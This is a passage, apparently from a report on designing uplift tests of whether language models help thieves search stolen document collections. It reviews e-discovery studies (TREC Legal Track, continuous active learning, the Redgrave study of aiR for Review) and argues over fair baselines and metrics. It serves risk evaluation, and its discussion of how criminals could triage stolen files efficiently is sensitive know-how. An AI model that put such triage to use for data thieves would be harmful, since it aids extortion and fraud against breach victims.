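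The second year allowed a fairer comparison. *Overview of the TREC 2007 Legal Track* (Tomlinson, Oard and colleagues, 2007) describes three tasks, which were a single automatic search, a second search after people had labelled some documents, and an interactive search in which people could keep revising their queries. For the automatic task, Tomlinson (2008), of the software company Open Text, compared the final negotiated query with seven alternatives. The alternatives included earlier versions from the negotiation, ranked searches using the query's keywords or the wording of the request, and a combination of several methods. When each method could return only as many documents as the negotiated query did, none of the alternatives had higher average recall. A carefully negotiated keyword query was therefore a respectable baseline, at least against the ranked retrieval of the time.

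In 2008, the organisers redesigned the interactive task to resemble a real document review. The four participating teams could use any mixture of software and human labour, and had to classify every document in the collection as relevant or not. They could also spend up to ten hours questioning the topic authority, the senior lawyer who decided what each request meant. Grossman and Cormack report that H5, a search company, reached 62.4% recall and 81.0% precision on one request after reading 7,992 of the tobacco archive's 6.9 million documents.

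H5's method was a kind of keyword search. Its staff worked out in detail what counted as relevant, then built many very specific queries, partly with automated help. Each query might catch only a few documents, but together they caught most of the relevant ones. The staff also sampled the results and revised the queries until they were accurate enough. H5's recall was about three times what Blair and Maron had measured, although the documents and requests were different. Readers can therefore tell little about how good a "keyword search" baseline is unless the tester also describes who wrote the queries and how much checking they did.

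The 2009 interactive task moved to Enron's email, with seven new requests and eleven teams. The collection held 569,034 distinct messages, or 847,791 documents if attachments count separately (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*). The teams disagreed widely about which messages were relevant. For five of the seven requests, less than 5% of the messages flagged by at least one team were flagged by every team.

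The amount of effort also affected the results. A law firm and its software partner answered one request, about contacts with financial analysts, at low, medium and high levels of effort, and flagged 241, 305 and 33,501 messages respectively. The counts alone don't show which answer was best, but the searchers and the request were much the same each time. A tester who limits the baseline group's time may therefore be measuring a very different search from the one a determined thief would run.

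In its last two years, the track focused more on software that learns from labelled examples, and its only task in 2011 was to test such software.

### Software-assisted teams against human reviewers

None of these tests had directly compared the teams' methods with having people read every document, which many lawyers still believed was the most reliable method. Grossman and Cormack used the 2009 results to make that comparison. They chose five requests. H5 had answered one, and the University of Waterloo had answered the other four by combining searching with software that learned from the team's decisions. Law students and professional reviewers had labelled samples of the email for TREC, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how those reviewers would have done on the whole collection. They scored both the teams and the reviewers against the final labels, after the teams' appeals.

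| Request | Team: recall / precision | Reviewers: recall / precision | Documents the team read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% | 6,145 |
| Deals under a particular accounting rule | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% | 12,646 |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% | 4,369 |
| Destroying or keeping documents (H5) | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% | 20,000 |
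| Football and gambling on it | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% | 34,446 |
| Average | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% | 15,521 |

The teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the 836,165 documents in Grossman and Cormack's count, or 1.9% on average. Their precision was much higher on every request except football, which almost anybody can recognise. The evidence on recall is weaker, because the teams were clearly ahead on only two requests and the difference in the averages was small enough to be due to chance. Cormack and Grossman's 2026 paper gives these results differently, as a range from 67.3% precision at 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision at 69.2% recall. The 2011 figures pair 67.3% recall with 88.4% precision, and 86.5% recall with 69.2% precision.

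The law students' 5% precision on the commodity deals is consistent with judging most of the documents they read correctly, because richness was low. The team's results imply that about 2,500 documents were relevant. To have 75.6% recall and 5% precision, the students would have had to flag about 1,900 of those and about 36,000 irrelevant ones, which is only about 4% of the irrelevant documents in the collection.

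The estimate also depends heavily on a few labels. TREC sampled sparsely from the documents that no team had flagged, so each one in the sample for this request represented about 266 of them. Ten mistaken "relevant" labels there would count as 2,660 false alarms, more than the number of documents that were actually relevant. Grossman and Cormack calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain the gap in precision, but the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact 5% figure.

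### How fair the comparison was

Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they chose two of the eleven teams because those teams seemed most likely to show that software could beat manual review. Their title claims only that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective. Their results therefore show what very good teams achieved, but are weak evidence of what an average user of such software would achieve.

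Grossman and Cormack both took part in the exercise they were analysing. Cormack was on the Waterloo team, and Grossman was the topic authority for the request that H5 answered, which gave her the final say on which disputed documents were relevant. H5 used more than half of its ten hours of consultation, which only three other submissions did. Asking the topic authority more questions is a sensible way to run a search and should improve the results, but it makes it harder to separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of the advice.

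The appeals probably helped the teams, which could challenge reviewers' labels that hurt their scores, while the reviewers could not appeal. Grossman and Cormack point out that some reviewer errors went unchallenged and stayed in the answer key, where they counted in the reviewers' favour. They also argue that the reviewers benefited from guidelines for the accounting request that named the relevant deals, which the teams had to work out for themselves, and from samples with a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection. People reading all 836,165 documents would have seen relevant ones less often, and might have missed more through boredom. The net effect of these biases is unclear. An uplift test can avoid the bias from appeals by letting both groups appeal.

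William Webber re-examined the manual reviewers' work in 2011 and found that individual reviewers varied widely, with the best about as reliable as the software-assisted teams. This weakens the case against human reading itself, and suggests that better selection and checking of reviewers would have narrowed the gap between them and those teams. A law firm would normally do some of that checking, but the TREC comparison used the reviewers' first decisions.

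Software had a smaller advantage in an earlier comparison, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot's re-review of the Verizon merger documents, which also included two software-assisted teams. Scored against the company's original selection, these teams reached 46% and 53% recall, compared with 49% and 53% for the two manual teams. Their precision was 27% and 30%, compared with 20% and 18%. The original selection was a questionable standard to score against, and Grossman and Cormack consider the result inconclusive. Neither study suggests that reading every document finds more of the relevant ones than using software does.

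### Choosing a baseline for an uplift test

Since human reviewers make this many mistakes, a tester should not treat their ordinary decisions as correct. Some recent tests of language models still score the model against those decisions. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), for example, reports 89% recall and 85% precision for a commercial tool measured this way. Such figures measure how closely the model agrees with the reviewers, and a model that corrected their errors would score lower. To find out whether the model is better than a person, the tester has to score both against a separate, more careful answer key.

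Searchers' confidence in their own results can distort a test that measures time. If participants stop when they feel they have found enough, a group with a language model might finish in half the time only because the model's fluent answers satisfied them sooner. Their recall could be lower than the other group's without anyone in either group noticing. The tester can avoid this by giving both groups the same time and comparing what they found, or by measuring how long each group took to reach the same true recall.

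Suppose a language model finds 400 of the 500 valuable files in a collection. A keyword search as poor as the one in Blair and Maron's study would find 100, so the model appears to find four times as many. A search as good as the average of the H5 and Waterloo teams would find about 384, nearly as many as the model. Most thieves are not search specialists, so the right baseline for a particular thief may be well below those teams' results. But the tester should justify a weaker baseline using what is known about the thief, and shouldn't create one by accident by giving the control group a basic search box and half an hour.

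The baseline affects measured speed even more. Waterloo's reviewers spent about 118 hours on their four requests, or roughly 30 hours each, not counting the work of building the software. They took about 22 seconds per document while searching, but only 3 seconds when the software chose the documents and they could record each decision with one key. Oard and Webber cite manual review rates from about 15 documents an hour in one very large legal review to an industry average of 50 to 60. Even at 60 an hour, reading all 836,165 documents would take nearly 14,000 hours, more than 450 times as long as Waterloo needed for one request. Testers could therefore report a speed-up of several hundred times for a language model no faster than this 2009 system if they compared it with someone reading every file.

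## Classifiers that learn from a reviewer's decisions

The University of Waterloo's 2009 results came partly from software that learned from the team's own decisions. Cormack and Grossman later turned this method into a fixed procedure called continuous active learning (CAL), in which software repeatedly shows the reviewer the documents most likely to be relevant and retrains on each decision. Other methods without a language model have rarely beaten CAL in published tests, so it is the hardest baseline to beat in an uplift test. It is less clear whether a thief would use it.

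### How continuous active learning works

The version in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) needs only one relevant document to start, or a short description of what such a document would say. The software also needs irrelevant examples, so it temporarily treats 100 randomly chosen documents as irrelevant. When relevant documents are rare, nearly all of these labels are right. The software draws a new random 100 in each round, so an occasional wrong label has little lasting effect.

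The software then turns every document into a list of weighted words. A word's weight rises with the number of times it appears in the document and falls with the number of documents that contain it. Suppose "meeting" appears in 20,000 of 100,000 files and "bribe" appears in 100. Each use of "meeting" counts for log₁₀(100,000/20,000), or 0.7, and each use of "bribe" counts for log₁₀(100,000/100), or 3. The software ignores very common words such as "the" and treats "search" and "searching" as the same word.

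A simple classifier, in this case a support vector machine, learns from the labelled examples how much each word should raise or lower a document's relevance score. It then scores each document by adding up these amounts. Word order has no effect, so "the company paid the inspector" and "the inspector paid the company" get the same score.

In each round, the reviewer reads the highest-scoring unread documents and marks each one relevant or irrelevant. The software adds these decisions to its examples, retrains, and ranks the remaining documents again. The first round has one document, and the number grows by about 10% each round, because retraining after every decision would take too long on a large collection. The rounds continue until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents or new ones become scarce.

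Retraining lets the classifier learn words that nobody thought of at the start. The paralegals in Blair and Maron's study missed documents that used the term "wire warp" for the "trap correction". In a CAL review, one document that used "wire warp" alongside familiar words could be enough to raise the scores of others that used only "wire warp".

A gain curve shows how well this works by plotting recall against the number of documents reviewed. The table gives points on such a curve for a collection of 100,000 files, 500 of them valuable. The counts are invented, but recall at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 files matches the average results of a CAL system in a 2016 test described below.

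| Files read | Valuable files found | Recall | Files read per new valuable file |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 190 | 38% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 340 | 68% | 1.7 |
| 750 | 400 | 80% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 86% | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 465 | 93% | 29 |
| 3,000 | 480 | 96% | 67 |

The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. In the first 750 files, the CAL reviewer finds 400 valuable ones, whereas someone reading at random would find only about four. The last 15 valuable files in the table took far more reading per file, on average, than the first 465. A lawyer might have to do this extra reading, but an extortionist would not.

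### Training once or training continuously

Many legal software companies sold a different kind of tool, which trained a classifier once, after which reviewers read whatever it flagged. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared CAL with two such protocols. In simple passive learning, a person or a random draw chooses the training documents, while in simple active learning the software chooses the documents whose classification is least certain, since their labels should improve the classifier most.

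Cormack and Grossman simulated eight reviews, four using requests from the Enron exercise and four using real legal matters. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, with richness from 0.25% to 3.92%. Whenever a protocol required a human decision, the simulation used the label a reviewer had given the document in an earlier review. They then scored the results against a separate, more careful answer key.

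The table shows how many thousands of documents, including training documents, the reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall. CAL and simple active learning started with documents from a keyword search, and passive learning used random samples.

| Review | Responsive documents | CAL | Simple active learning | Simple passive learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 2,454 | 6 | 7 | 56 |
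| Deals under an accounting rule | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football | 8,850 | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 4,001 | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter B | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 1,170 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Legal matter D | 15,926 | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Passive learning required nearly twice to more than sixteen times as much reading as CAL. Simple active learning came close to CAL, but only because these figures assume that the reviewer stopped training at the ideal moment, which nobody could know in advance. For the prepaid deals, stopping after 2,000 training documents instead of 5,000 raised the total reading from 7,000 documents to 237,000. CAL avoids this decision because it never separates training from review.

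Random samples are a poor starting point when responsive documents are rare. For the financial forecasts, a random sample of 1,000 documents contained only two responsive ones. When Cormack and Grossman started CAL from that sample, it needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when it started from a simple keyword search. Even weak searches worked. The one for football consisted of the word "football" and an employee's name, and found only 49% of the responsive documents by itself.

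A random sample can also miss every relevant file of one type. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection with a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1% of each type is relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but perhaps no relevant spreadsheets. The classifier might then learn to reject all spreadsheets, even though they could be the most valuable files to a fraudster.

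The simulation measures effort by the number of documents reviewed, not the time spent. Its reviewer always gives the same document the same label, whereas real reviewers get tired and change their minds. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the result, since they developed CAL, advocate it, and hold patents on related methods, including *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach* (listed by Justia).

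CAL also compares well with an expert who reads every document. Virginia's senior state records archivist had classified about 402,000 emails from a former governor's administration. Grossman and Cormack ran CAL on the same emails, using the archivist's decisions as feedback. They then had him judge again a sample of the emails on which he and CAL disagreed, without seeing his earlier answers. Across three questions, CAL's recall was 90–96% when measured against his final decisions, and the recall of his original review was 89–97%. CAL's precision was somewhat higher than his, at 80–96% compared with 75–91%.

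### A baseline open to challengers

In 2015 and 2016, TREC's Total Recall Track let other teams try to beat CAL. The organisers gave every team a free, fully automatic CAL system, the Baseline Model Implementation (BMI). Teams could modify it, build their own system, or have people search by any method they liked.

A central server stored the correct relevance judgments. Teams submitted documents one at a time, and the server immediately returned the judgment for each, in place of a human reviewer. It could therefore record recall after every submission and plot an exact gain curve. For sensitive collections, the organisers ran the teams' software on a machine with no internet connection and returned only summary scores. A tester with private company files could do the same.

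*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) explains how the organisers compared searches for topics of very different sizes. They set a reading limit of aR + b documents, where R is the number of relevant documents, a is the number of documents allowed for each relevant one, and b is a fixed number of extra documents. With 500 relevant documents, a = 2 and b = 100, the limit is 1,100. This works for scoring, but a searcher can't use it to decide when to stop because only the organisers know R.

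The main 2016 test used 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida and 34 topics, such as the 2000 election recount. The table shows average recall for the baseline, which was given only each topic's short title, and for the two commercial teams that used human searchers.

| Documents submitted | BMI | eDiscoveryTeam | catres |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R | 68% | 67% | 51% |
| 2R | 86% | 79% | 72% |
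| 4R | 93% | 84% | 83% |
| When the team would have stopped | 95% | 74% | 74% |

No entrant in either year, automatic or human-assisted, consistently found more than BMI for the same effort. One academic team did slightly better on the Bush emails, but not on the other 2016 collections, and its software took more than a week to process 2.1 million Illinois emails that BMI processed in several hours. Some human-assisted teams also did not submit every document they read, so the table may understate their effort.

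BMI's lead depends partly on who labels the documents. Three other assessors independently relabelled 50 documents per topic. When their majority vote determined relevance, eDiscoveryTeam had 66% recall after R documents, compared with 59% for BMI. After another 1,000 documents, BMI led by 86% to 77%. These estimates rest on small samples, but they leave open the possibility that a skilled human searcher does better at the start, the stage that matters most to an extortionist.

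The organisers chose which Bush emails to label using methods similar to BMI, which could have favoured BMI. Grossman and colleagues reply that it got similar results on collections labelled independently, including hospital records and tweets. They also checked whether BMI found mainly routine material. After R documents, it had found 74% of the emails that assessors considered "important" and 68% of all relevant emails. This is some evidence that BMI would also find the emails an extortionist wants, but emails important to the history of Florida are not necessarily ones that somebody would pay to suppress.

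### Why a fixed number of labels can be enough

With CAL, a person reads every relevant document it finds. Reaching 80% recall on 500 valuable files therefore takes at least 400 readings, and took 750 in the example above. With 50,000 valuable files and a gain curve of the same shape, it would take 75,000 readings. The four Enron reviews in the 2014 comparison used the same collection. The two with about 2,000 responsive documents needed 6,000 readings each, and the two with about 9,000 needed 11,000 each. Adding worthless files increases the number of readings much less, because the reviewer rarely sees them.

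Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, introduced a variant called S-CAL to remove this limit. The software draws a large random sample of the collection and works through it in ranked batches, as in CAL. Once the batches get large, the reviewer labels only some of the documents in each, and each label stands for several documents. If the reviewer labels 30 documents from a batch of 300 and finds 6 relevant, the software estimates that the batch contains 60 relevant documents.

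Adding up these estimates from the top batch to the bottom gives an estimate of the whole gain curve, including the total number of relevant documents. The user can then choose a point on the curve, such as 80% recall, and the trained classifier labels the rest of the collection by itself.

The reviewer's effort depends on the number of batches, not on how many relevant documents they contain. Each batch is about 10% larger than the last, so a sample ten times as large takes only about 24 more batches, or about 720 more labels at 30 per batch. If the sample stays the same size while the collection grows, the number of labels stays fixed too. In their recent work on the opioid documents, Cormack and Grossman roughly matched a commercial language-model tool with 2,000 labels.

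S-CAL doesn't always take less work than CAL. When there are 500 valuable files, CAL takes 750 readings and S-CAL takes 2,000 labels. S-CAL's final list also contains unchecked mistakes, and opening every file on it would take the effort that S-CAL was meant to save. It suits a fraudster who wants many usable files better than an extortionist, who has to read the damaging documents anyway. An intelligence service looking for a single item may get nothing from it, since a sample of one file in ten would miss that item nine times in ten.

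### Is this a fair baseline for a thief?

The software is easy to obtain and run. BMI is free, and users don't have to adjust it for each collection. Cormack and Grossman report that S-CAL trains and runs in 8 seconds on an ordinary computer once the documents have been converted to word weights, which takes less than an hour.

Labels are harder for a thief to get. TREC's server returned each one instantly from the official key, whereas a thief has to read each document and decide. Showing less text might reduce this work. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, simulated reviewers who judged single sentences instead of whole documents. They found comparable accuracy with less effort, assuming that a sentence is quicker to judge. But a sentence such as "call me about the thing" may mean little by itself.

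The reviewer must also be able to read the language of the files. A Russian-speaking gang with Berlin's files would need someone who knows German, or a translation program, before CAL could help. The 2015 version of CAL also prepares words in a way designed for English, although the 2014 version avoided this by using short strings of characters.

Knowing what to look for may be the biggest obstacle. In legal matter A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked responsive were responsive according to the final key, but CAL still reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents. That reviewer marked too much but missed nothing. In the other seven reviews, the simulated reviewers caught at least 84% of the responsive documents. An outsider who doesn't recognise a project's code name could instead mark valuable files worthless, which would train the classifier to rank similar files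 lower. The 2014 comparison provides little evidence of how well CAL would work with such a reviewer.

CAL can also struggle when it has little to learn from, as it did in the 2015 tests on some topics with few relevant documents besides the starting one. Cormack and Grossman argue that such failures are obvious, because almost nothing relevant turns up, and that the user can start again with another document. A lawyer who expects to find something would probably notice the failure, but a thief might conclude that the files were worthless.

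Lawyers have budgets and technical support, but Cormack and Grossman wrote in 2014 that the profession had been slow to adopt these methods. In 2018, the two still described the typical review as narrowing the collection by keywords, dates or people and then reading what was left. Criminals seem even less likely to use CAL routinely. The Salesloft Drift thief did not need a trained classifier to search for passwords and access keys.

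A tester therefore needs to distinguish two baselines. The available baseline, used so far, is the best search the thief could carry out without a language model. For many collections, that means CAL or S-CAL combined with keyword search. The customary baseline is the search a thief without a language model would probably carry out in practice, such as a keyword search followed by skimming.

Comparing a language model with only the customary search or only CAL can mislead. If the model finds far more than the customary search but little more than CAL, free software already offered most of the gain. A thief could still benefit from the full gain if the model is the first tool that the thief finds easy enough to use.

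The CAL group should have time to learn the software before the test, or its results will reflect unfamiliarity with it. For the customary baseline, incident investigators may be able to describe how thieves search, though they mostly see the thieves who left traces.

The tester must also keep language models out of the baseline's labelling. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can now make the relevance judgments that people used to make for such searches. A CAL system that learns from a model's labels belongs with the language-model searches, even though it uses the same classifier as the baseline.

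## Language models against legal review teams

CAL depends on a reviewer's decisions about individual documents, which a thief may struggle to make. A language model can instead work from a written description of what to look for. In a comparison published in June 2026, a model found 88% of the responsive documents in a collection, while 24 reviewers using software that learned from their decisions found 64%. Cormack and Grossman later reanalysed the data and concluded that the two figures came from different kinds of review, and that the model was no more accurate when both methods followed the same rules.

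### How a model reviews a document

Before a large review, senior lawyers usually write a protocol for junior reviewers that defines which documents count as responsive. A model can work from much the same text. The review software sends the model the criteria and one document at a time, and the model returns a category, a short reason and usually some quotations from the document. In aiR for Review, the commercial tool used in two of the studies below, the categories include "highly relevant", "relevant", "borderline", "not relevant" and "junk". The user decides whether borderline documents count as flagged.

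Unlike a CAL classifier, a language model used this way doesn't improve as the review goes on. According to Relativity's documentation, the model in *aiR for Review* assesses each document separately and doesn't learn from earlier ones. If one file shows that employees called the "trap correction" the "wire warp", the model can't use that in the next file unless somebody adds it to the criteria. It may still recognise "unfortunate situation" as a reference to an accident without help, because it has a general knowledge of language.

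The model also needs no examples of valuable files. This could matter most to an intelligence service looking for a single item, because a classifier would have no similar files to learn from. But someone still has to write the criteria, and usually has to test and revise them on small samples. An outsider may not know enough about the victim to do this well.

### The Redgrave study

Redgrave LLP, an American law firm that specialises in e-discovery, ran the June 2026 comparison on the 45,004 documents from the drug company Mallinckrodt described earlier. Keeling writes in *Results Are In* that the firm deliberately chose a difficult test. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal requirements. Mentioning opioids or their promotion was not enough.

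The human team used Relativity's active-learning software, which works much like CAL. The reviewers read 34,409 documents in the order the software suggested. They later labelled the other 10,595, which made the reanalysis possible. Cimplifi, which supplied the team, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were in a study. For the other review, a lawyer wrote the criteria and aiR for Review labelled every document.

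An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the model's output and marked 73 as responsive. The table compares both reviews with the expert's labels. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Model | Human team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Documents flagged in the sample | 224 | 120 |
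| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in recall, even though the gap rests on 17 documents. The difference in precision is less certain, because the two ranges overlap. The human team scored higher on F1, which combines recall and precision, with 49% to the model's 43%. A lawyer with a duty to find nearly everything would still prefer the model's result. So would a fraudster who could check each flagged file with little effort, but an extortionist with no time to read might not.

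The team's 64% recall is not unusually poor, since Grossman and Cormack estimated an average of 59% for the human reviewers in the 2009 Enron exercise. The team did not know it was missing so much, because its own quality check had reported 100%.

Keeling calls the study independent, and Redgrave, not Relativity, ran it. But Relativity made both tools, published Keeling's account on its blog, and uses the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test* to advertise a 98% reduction in review hours.

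### Ten changed labels

After finishing the sample, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and the model had flagged. This time he could read the model's reasons and quotations. He changed ten labels to responsive. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert moved another six to "borderline". Keeling presents the ten as responsive documents that the model helped the expert notice.

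Cameron, an analyst of legal technology, points out that the model may have persuaded the expert rather than corrected him. No second expert judged the disputed documents, so nobody knows whether the model's reasons were right or merely convincing. If they were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents (12%) and was a less reliable standard than the study assumed. If not, his changes reflect the model's persuasiveness more than the content of the documents.

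The Redgrave expert might have changed some of the labels even without seeing the model's reasons. The Virginia archivist changed his mind about some emails with no software involved. The Redgrave expert did not reread any documents without the model's reasons, so there is nothing to compare the ten changes with.

The second look could only help the model, because it covered only documents the model had flagged and the expert had rejected. Accepting all ten changes would raise the model's precision from 28.6% to 33% and its recall from 88% to 89%. The expert did not get a chance to reconsider the nine responsive documents the model had missed, or the 64 that he and the model had both accepted.

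Ahmadia and four co-authors, three of whom had worked on an earlier Relativity study, warn in *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026) that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and may make reviewers rely on it too much. In a test on stolen data, two experts could judge the disputed files, one with the model's reasons and one without, and swap roles halfway through. Comparing the labels made with and without the reasons would show how much the reasons change them. Testing whether the reasons improve the labels would require a third expert or planted files.

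### Who has the final say

The main argument in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis is about what happens after the software flags a document. In filtered review, a person reads each flagged document and makes the final decision, while unfiltered review counts every flagged document as found.

Suppose a collection contains 10 valuable files, and a search tool flags 30 files, including 9 of the valuable ones. Recall is 90% and precision is 30%. If a reviewer then reads the 30 files and keeps 12, of which 6 are valuable, recall falls to 60% and precision rises to 50%, although the tool's output is the same. Anyone who compared one tool's results after review with another's before review could mistake the reviewer's effect for a difference between the tools.

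The Redgrave study counted a document as found by the human team only if the software selected it and a reviewer also marked it responsive, but it counted the model's selections without any human check. The reviewers disagreed with the expert so often that no software could have reached much more than 64% recall after they filtered its selections. Cormack and Grossman calculated recall for both the software and the model, with and without the reviewers' filter.

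| | Model | Team's active-learning software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filtered: reviewers have the final say | 59.5% | 64% |
| Unfiltered: every selected document counts | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% recall should be read with caution because the team's software had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. A random selection of that size would have had about 76% recall. The model reached 88% recall while flagging only about 10,000 documents. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the team's software without a filter would probably cost too much to be proportionate. Their gain curves are better evidence. Where the model's results fall on those curves, the differences between the tools are within the sampling error.

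The filtered comparison also suggests that the model could save time. If the reviewers had read only the documents that the model flagged, they would have read about 70% fewer, and recall would have fallen only from 64% to 59.5%. But when Cormack and Grossman ran CAL on the same reviewers' labels, it beat both the model and the team's software at every point on the filtered gain curve. The model therefore offered uplift over this team's usual method but not over CAL, the best available one, at least for someone who intends to read every flagged document anyway.

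Keeling and his critics had already argued about human reviewers in 2021, when he was defending human review. He and his co-authors had claimed that human attorneys were better than software, partly because a team that checked the software's selections achieved very high precision. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that such a team is itself doing technology-assisted review, so its results can't show that unaided human review is better. Having people filter the software's selections usually raises precision and lowers recall, so people can look better or worse than software depending on which measure is emphasized.

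The reanalysis also shows that the human team's software put 97% of the responsive documents in front of the reviewers, who then rejected about a third of them. The model's advantage over the team was therefore in judging documents, not in finding them. When only its more confident categories counted, the model's labels had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert's, compared with 0.32 for the reviewers' labels. When borderline documents were included, as in the headline result, the model's overlap was 0.28. The model may have reached 0.42 because the lawyer who wrote the criteria happened to think like the expert.

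A thief who opens every flagged file still has to recognise which ones are valuable. If the thief doesn't understand why an email about a delayed inspection is damaging, it doesn't help that the software ranked it first. A model that explains why the email matters could help an outsider more than a better ranking would. The Redgrave study can't measure this because the only person who read the model's reasons was an expert. A tester could measure it by giving outsiders the same ranked files with and without the reasons and counting how many valuable files they recognise.

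### Matching the model with 2,000 labels

For unfiltered review, Cormack and Grossman tested S-CAL. They trained it on 2,000 of the human team's labels, none from the expert's sample, and repeated the test 20 times. On average, S-CAL roughly matched the language model, both with and without the borderline documents. Its overlap with the expert was 0.36, slightly higher than the 0.32 for the reviewers who had supplied its labels. A classifier can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data when their mistakes don't follow a consistent pattern.

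S-CAL also lets its user choose any point on the gain curve, including recall above 90%, which the model never reached. The model had only two practical settings: including the borderline documents or excluding them. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) also reports that trained classifiers judge relevance better than prompted language models in search experiments.

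Labelling 2,000 documents at the human team's pace would still take roughly 50 to 65 hours, compared with the 18 hours the lawyer spent on the model's review. An hour of the lawyer's time probably costs more, and running the model costs money too, but Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges beyond a basic allowance. ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* gives a range of $0.11 to $0.50 per document for AI review in general, which would be about $5,000 to $22,500 for the Redgrave documents.

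Cormack and Grossman have a stake in S-CAL's success. They also ran it after the study ended, using existing labels, whereas the model and the human team had to do the review in real time. Redgrave deserves credit for giving its critics the data.

### How far the result carries

The study covers one legal matter, one human team and one attempt at writing criteria. Redgrave has kept the criteria and the method of developing them confidential, so nobody else can repeat the model's review or tell how much of its success came from the lawyer's skill. The opioid litigation is also famous, so the model may have been trained on accounts of it.

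Keeling attributes the model's low precision partly to the small share of responsive documents (the richness), which was 7.3%. Cormack and Grossman reply that the best teams in the 2009 Enron exercise had much higher precision on requests with far lower richness. The Enron requests may have been easier to judge, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of the model's low precision was due to richness.

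If Keeling is right, however, the model could do much worse on a typical breach. In the sample, it flagged 160 (17%) of the 927 documents that the expert had rejected. At the same rates, in the 100,000-file example with 500 valuable files, it would flag about 440 valuable files and about 17,000 worthless ones, so a thief would have to open about 40 flagged files to find each valuable one. The number would probably be lower in practice, because many of the worthless files in a breach are system files and photos that a model could easily reject. It could also be lower if the thief ignored borderline files, but the thief would then miss more of the valuable ones.

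### Other tests

Relativity had tested the idea before it sold the tool. In *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), its staff and others from the company Redgrave Data applied GPT-4 to a live lawsuit with about 134,000 documents. The model had 96% recall and 60% precision, while the first-level reviewers had 55% recall and 91% precision. The newer GPT-4 Turbo had 89% recall and 61% precision. Both models received only the initial protocol, while the reviewers could learn about the case as they worked.

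The senior lawyers who labelled the 547 documents in the answer key could see both the reviewers' decisions and the model's output, though the key had no obvious bias toward either side. The reviewers' low recall depends heavily on 38 of those documents, which the reviewers rejected but the model and the senior lawyers accepted. Because of the sampling method, these 38 represented about 23,000 documents in the full collection. If the model's explanations swayed the lawyers on even a few of them, the reviewers' estimated recall would be too low.

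Everlaw's *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data* also reports a company's test of its own product. It covers 7,737 documents from four active lawsuits. In the one case that allowed a direct comparison, the model beat first-level reviewers on recall by 36%. This is weak evidence of a general advantage because it is a single comparison, chosen and run by the seller.

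Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave worked with an e-discovery vendor on another test of aiR for Review, using a client's documents from a closed regulatory investigation. The advance version of *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* overstated the model's recall as 89%. The final article, in Journal of Technology Law & Policy, corrects this to 83.9% and gives precision as 84.7%. It also describes an answer key made more carefully than the original reviewers' ordinary decisions. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 test documents between them and relabelled every one. They were told not to defer to the model's labels or the earlier ones, though the article does not say whether they could see either set.

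The model put 368 documents in the borderline category, and 69 of these were responsive. Counting all 368 as flagged would have raised recall to 96.2% but cut precision to 58.4%. Precision is high either way, partly because 35% of the test documents were responsive, far more than a thief could expect. The article says the model found about as many responsive documents as the attorneys did, with fewer false alarms, but gives no recall or precision for the attorneys.

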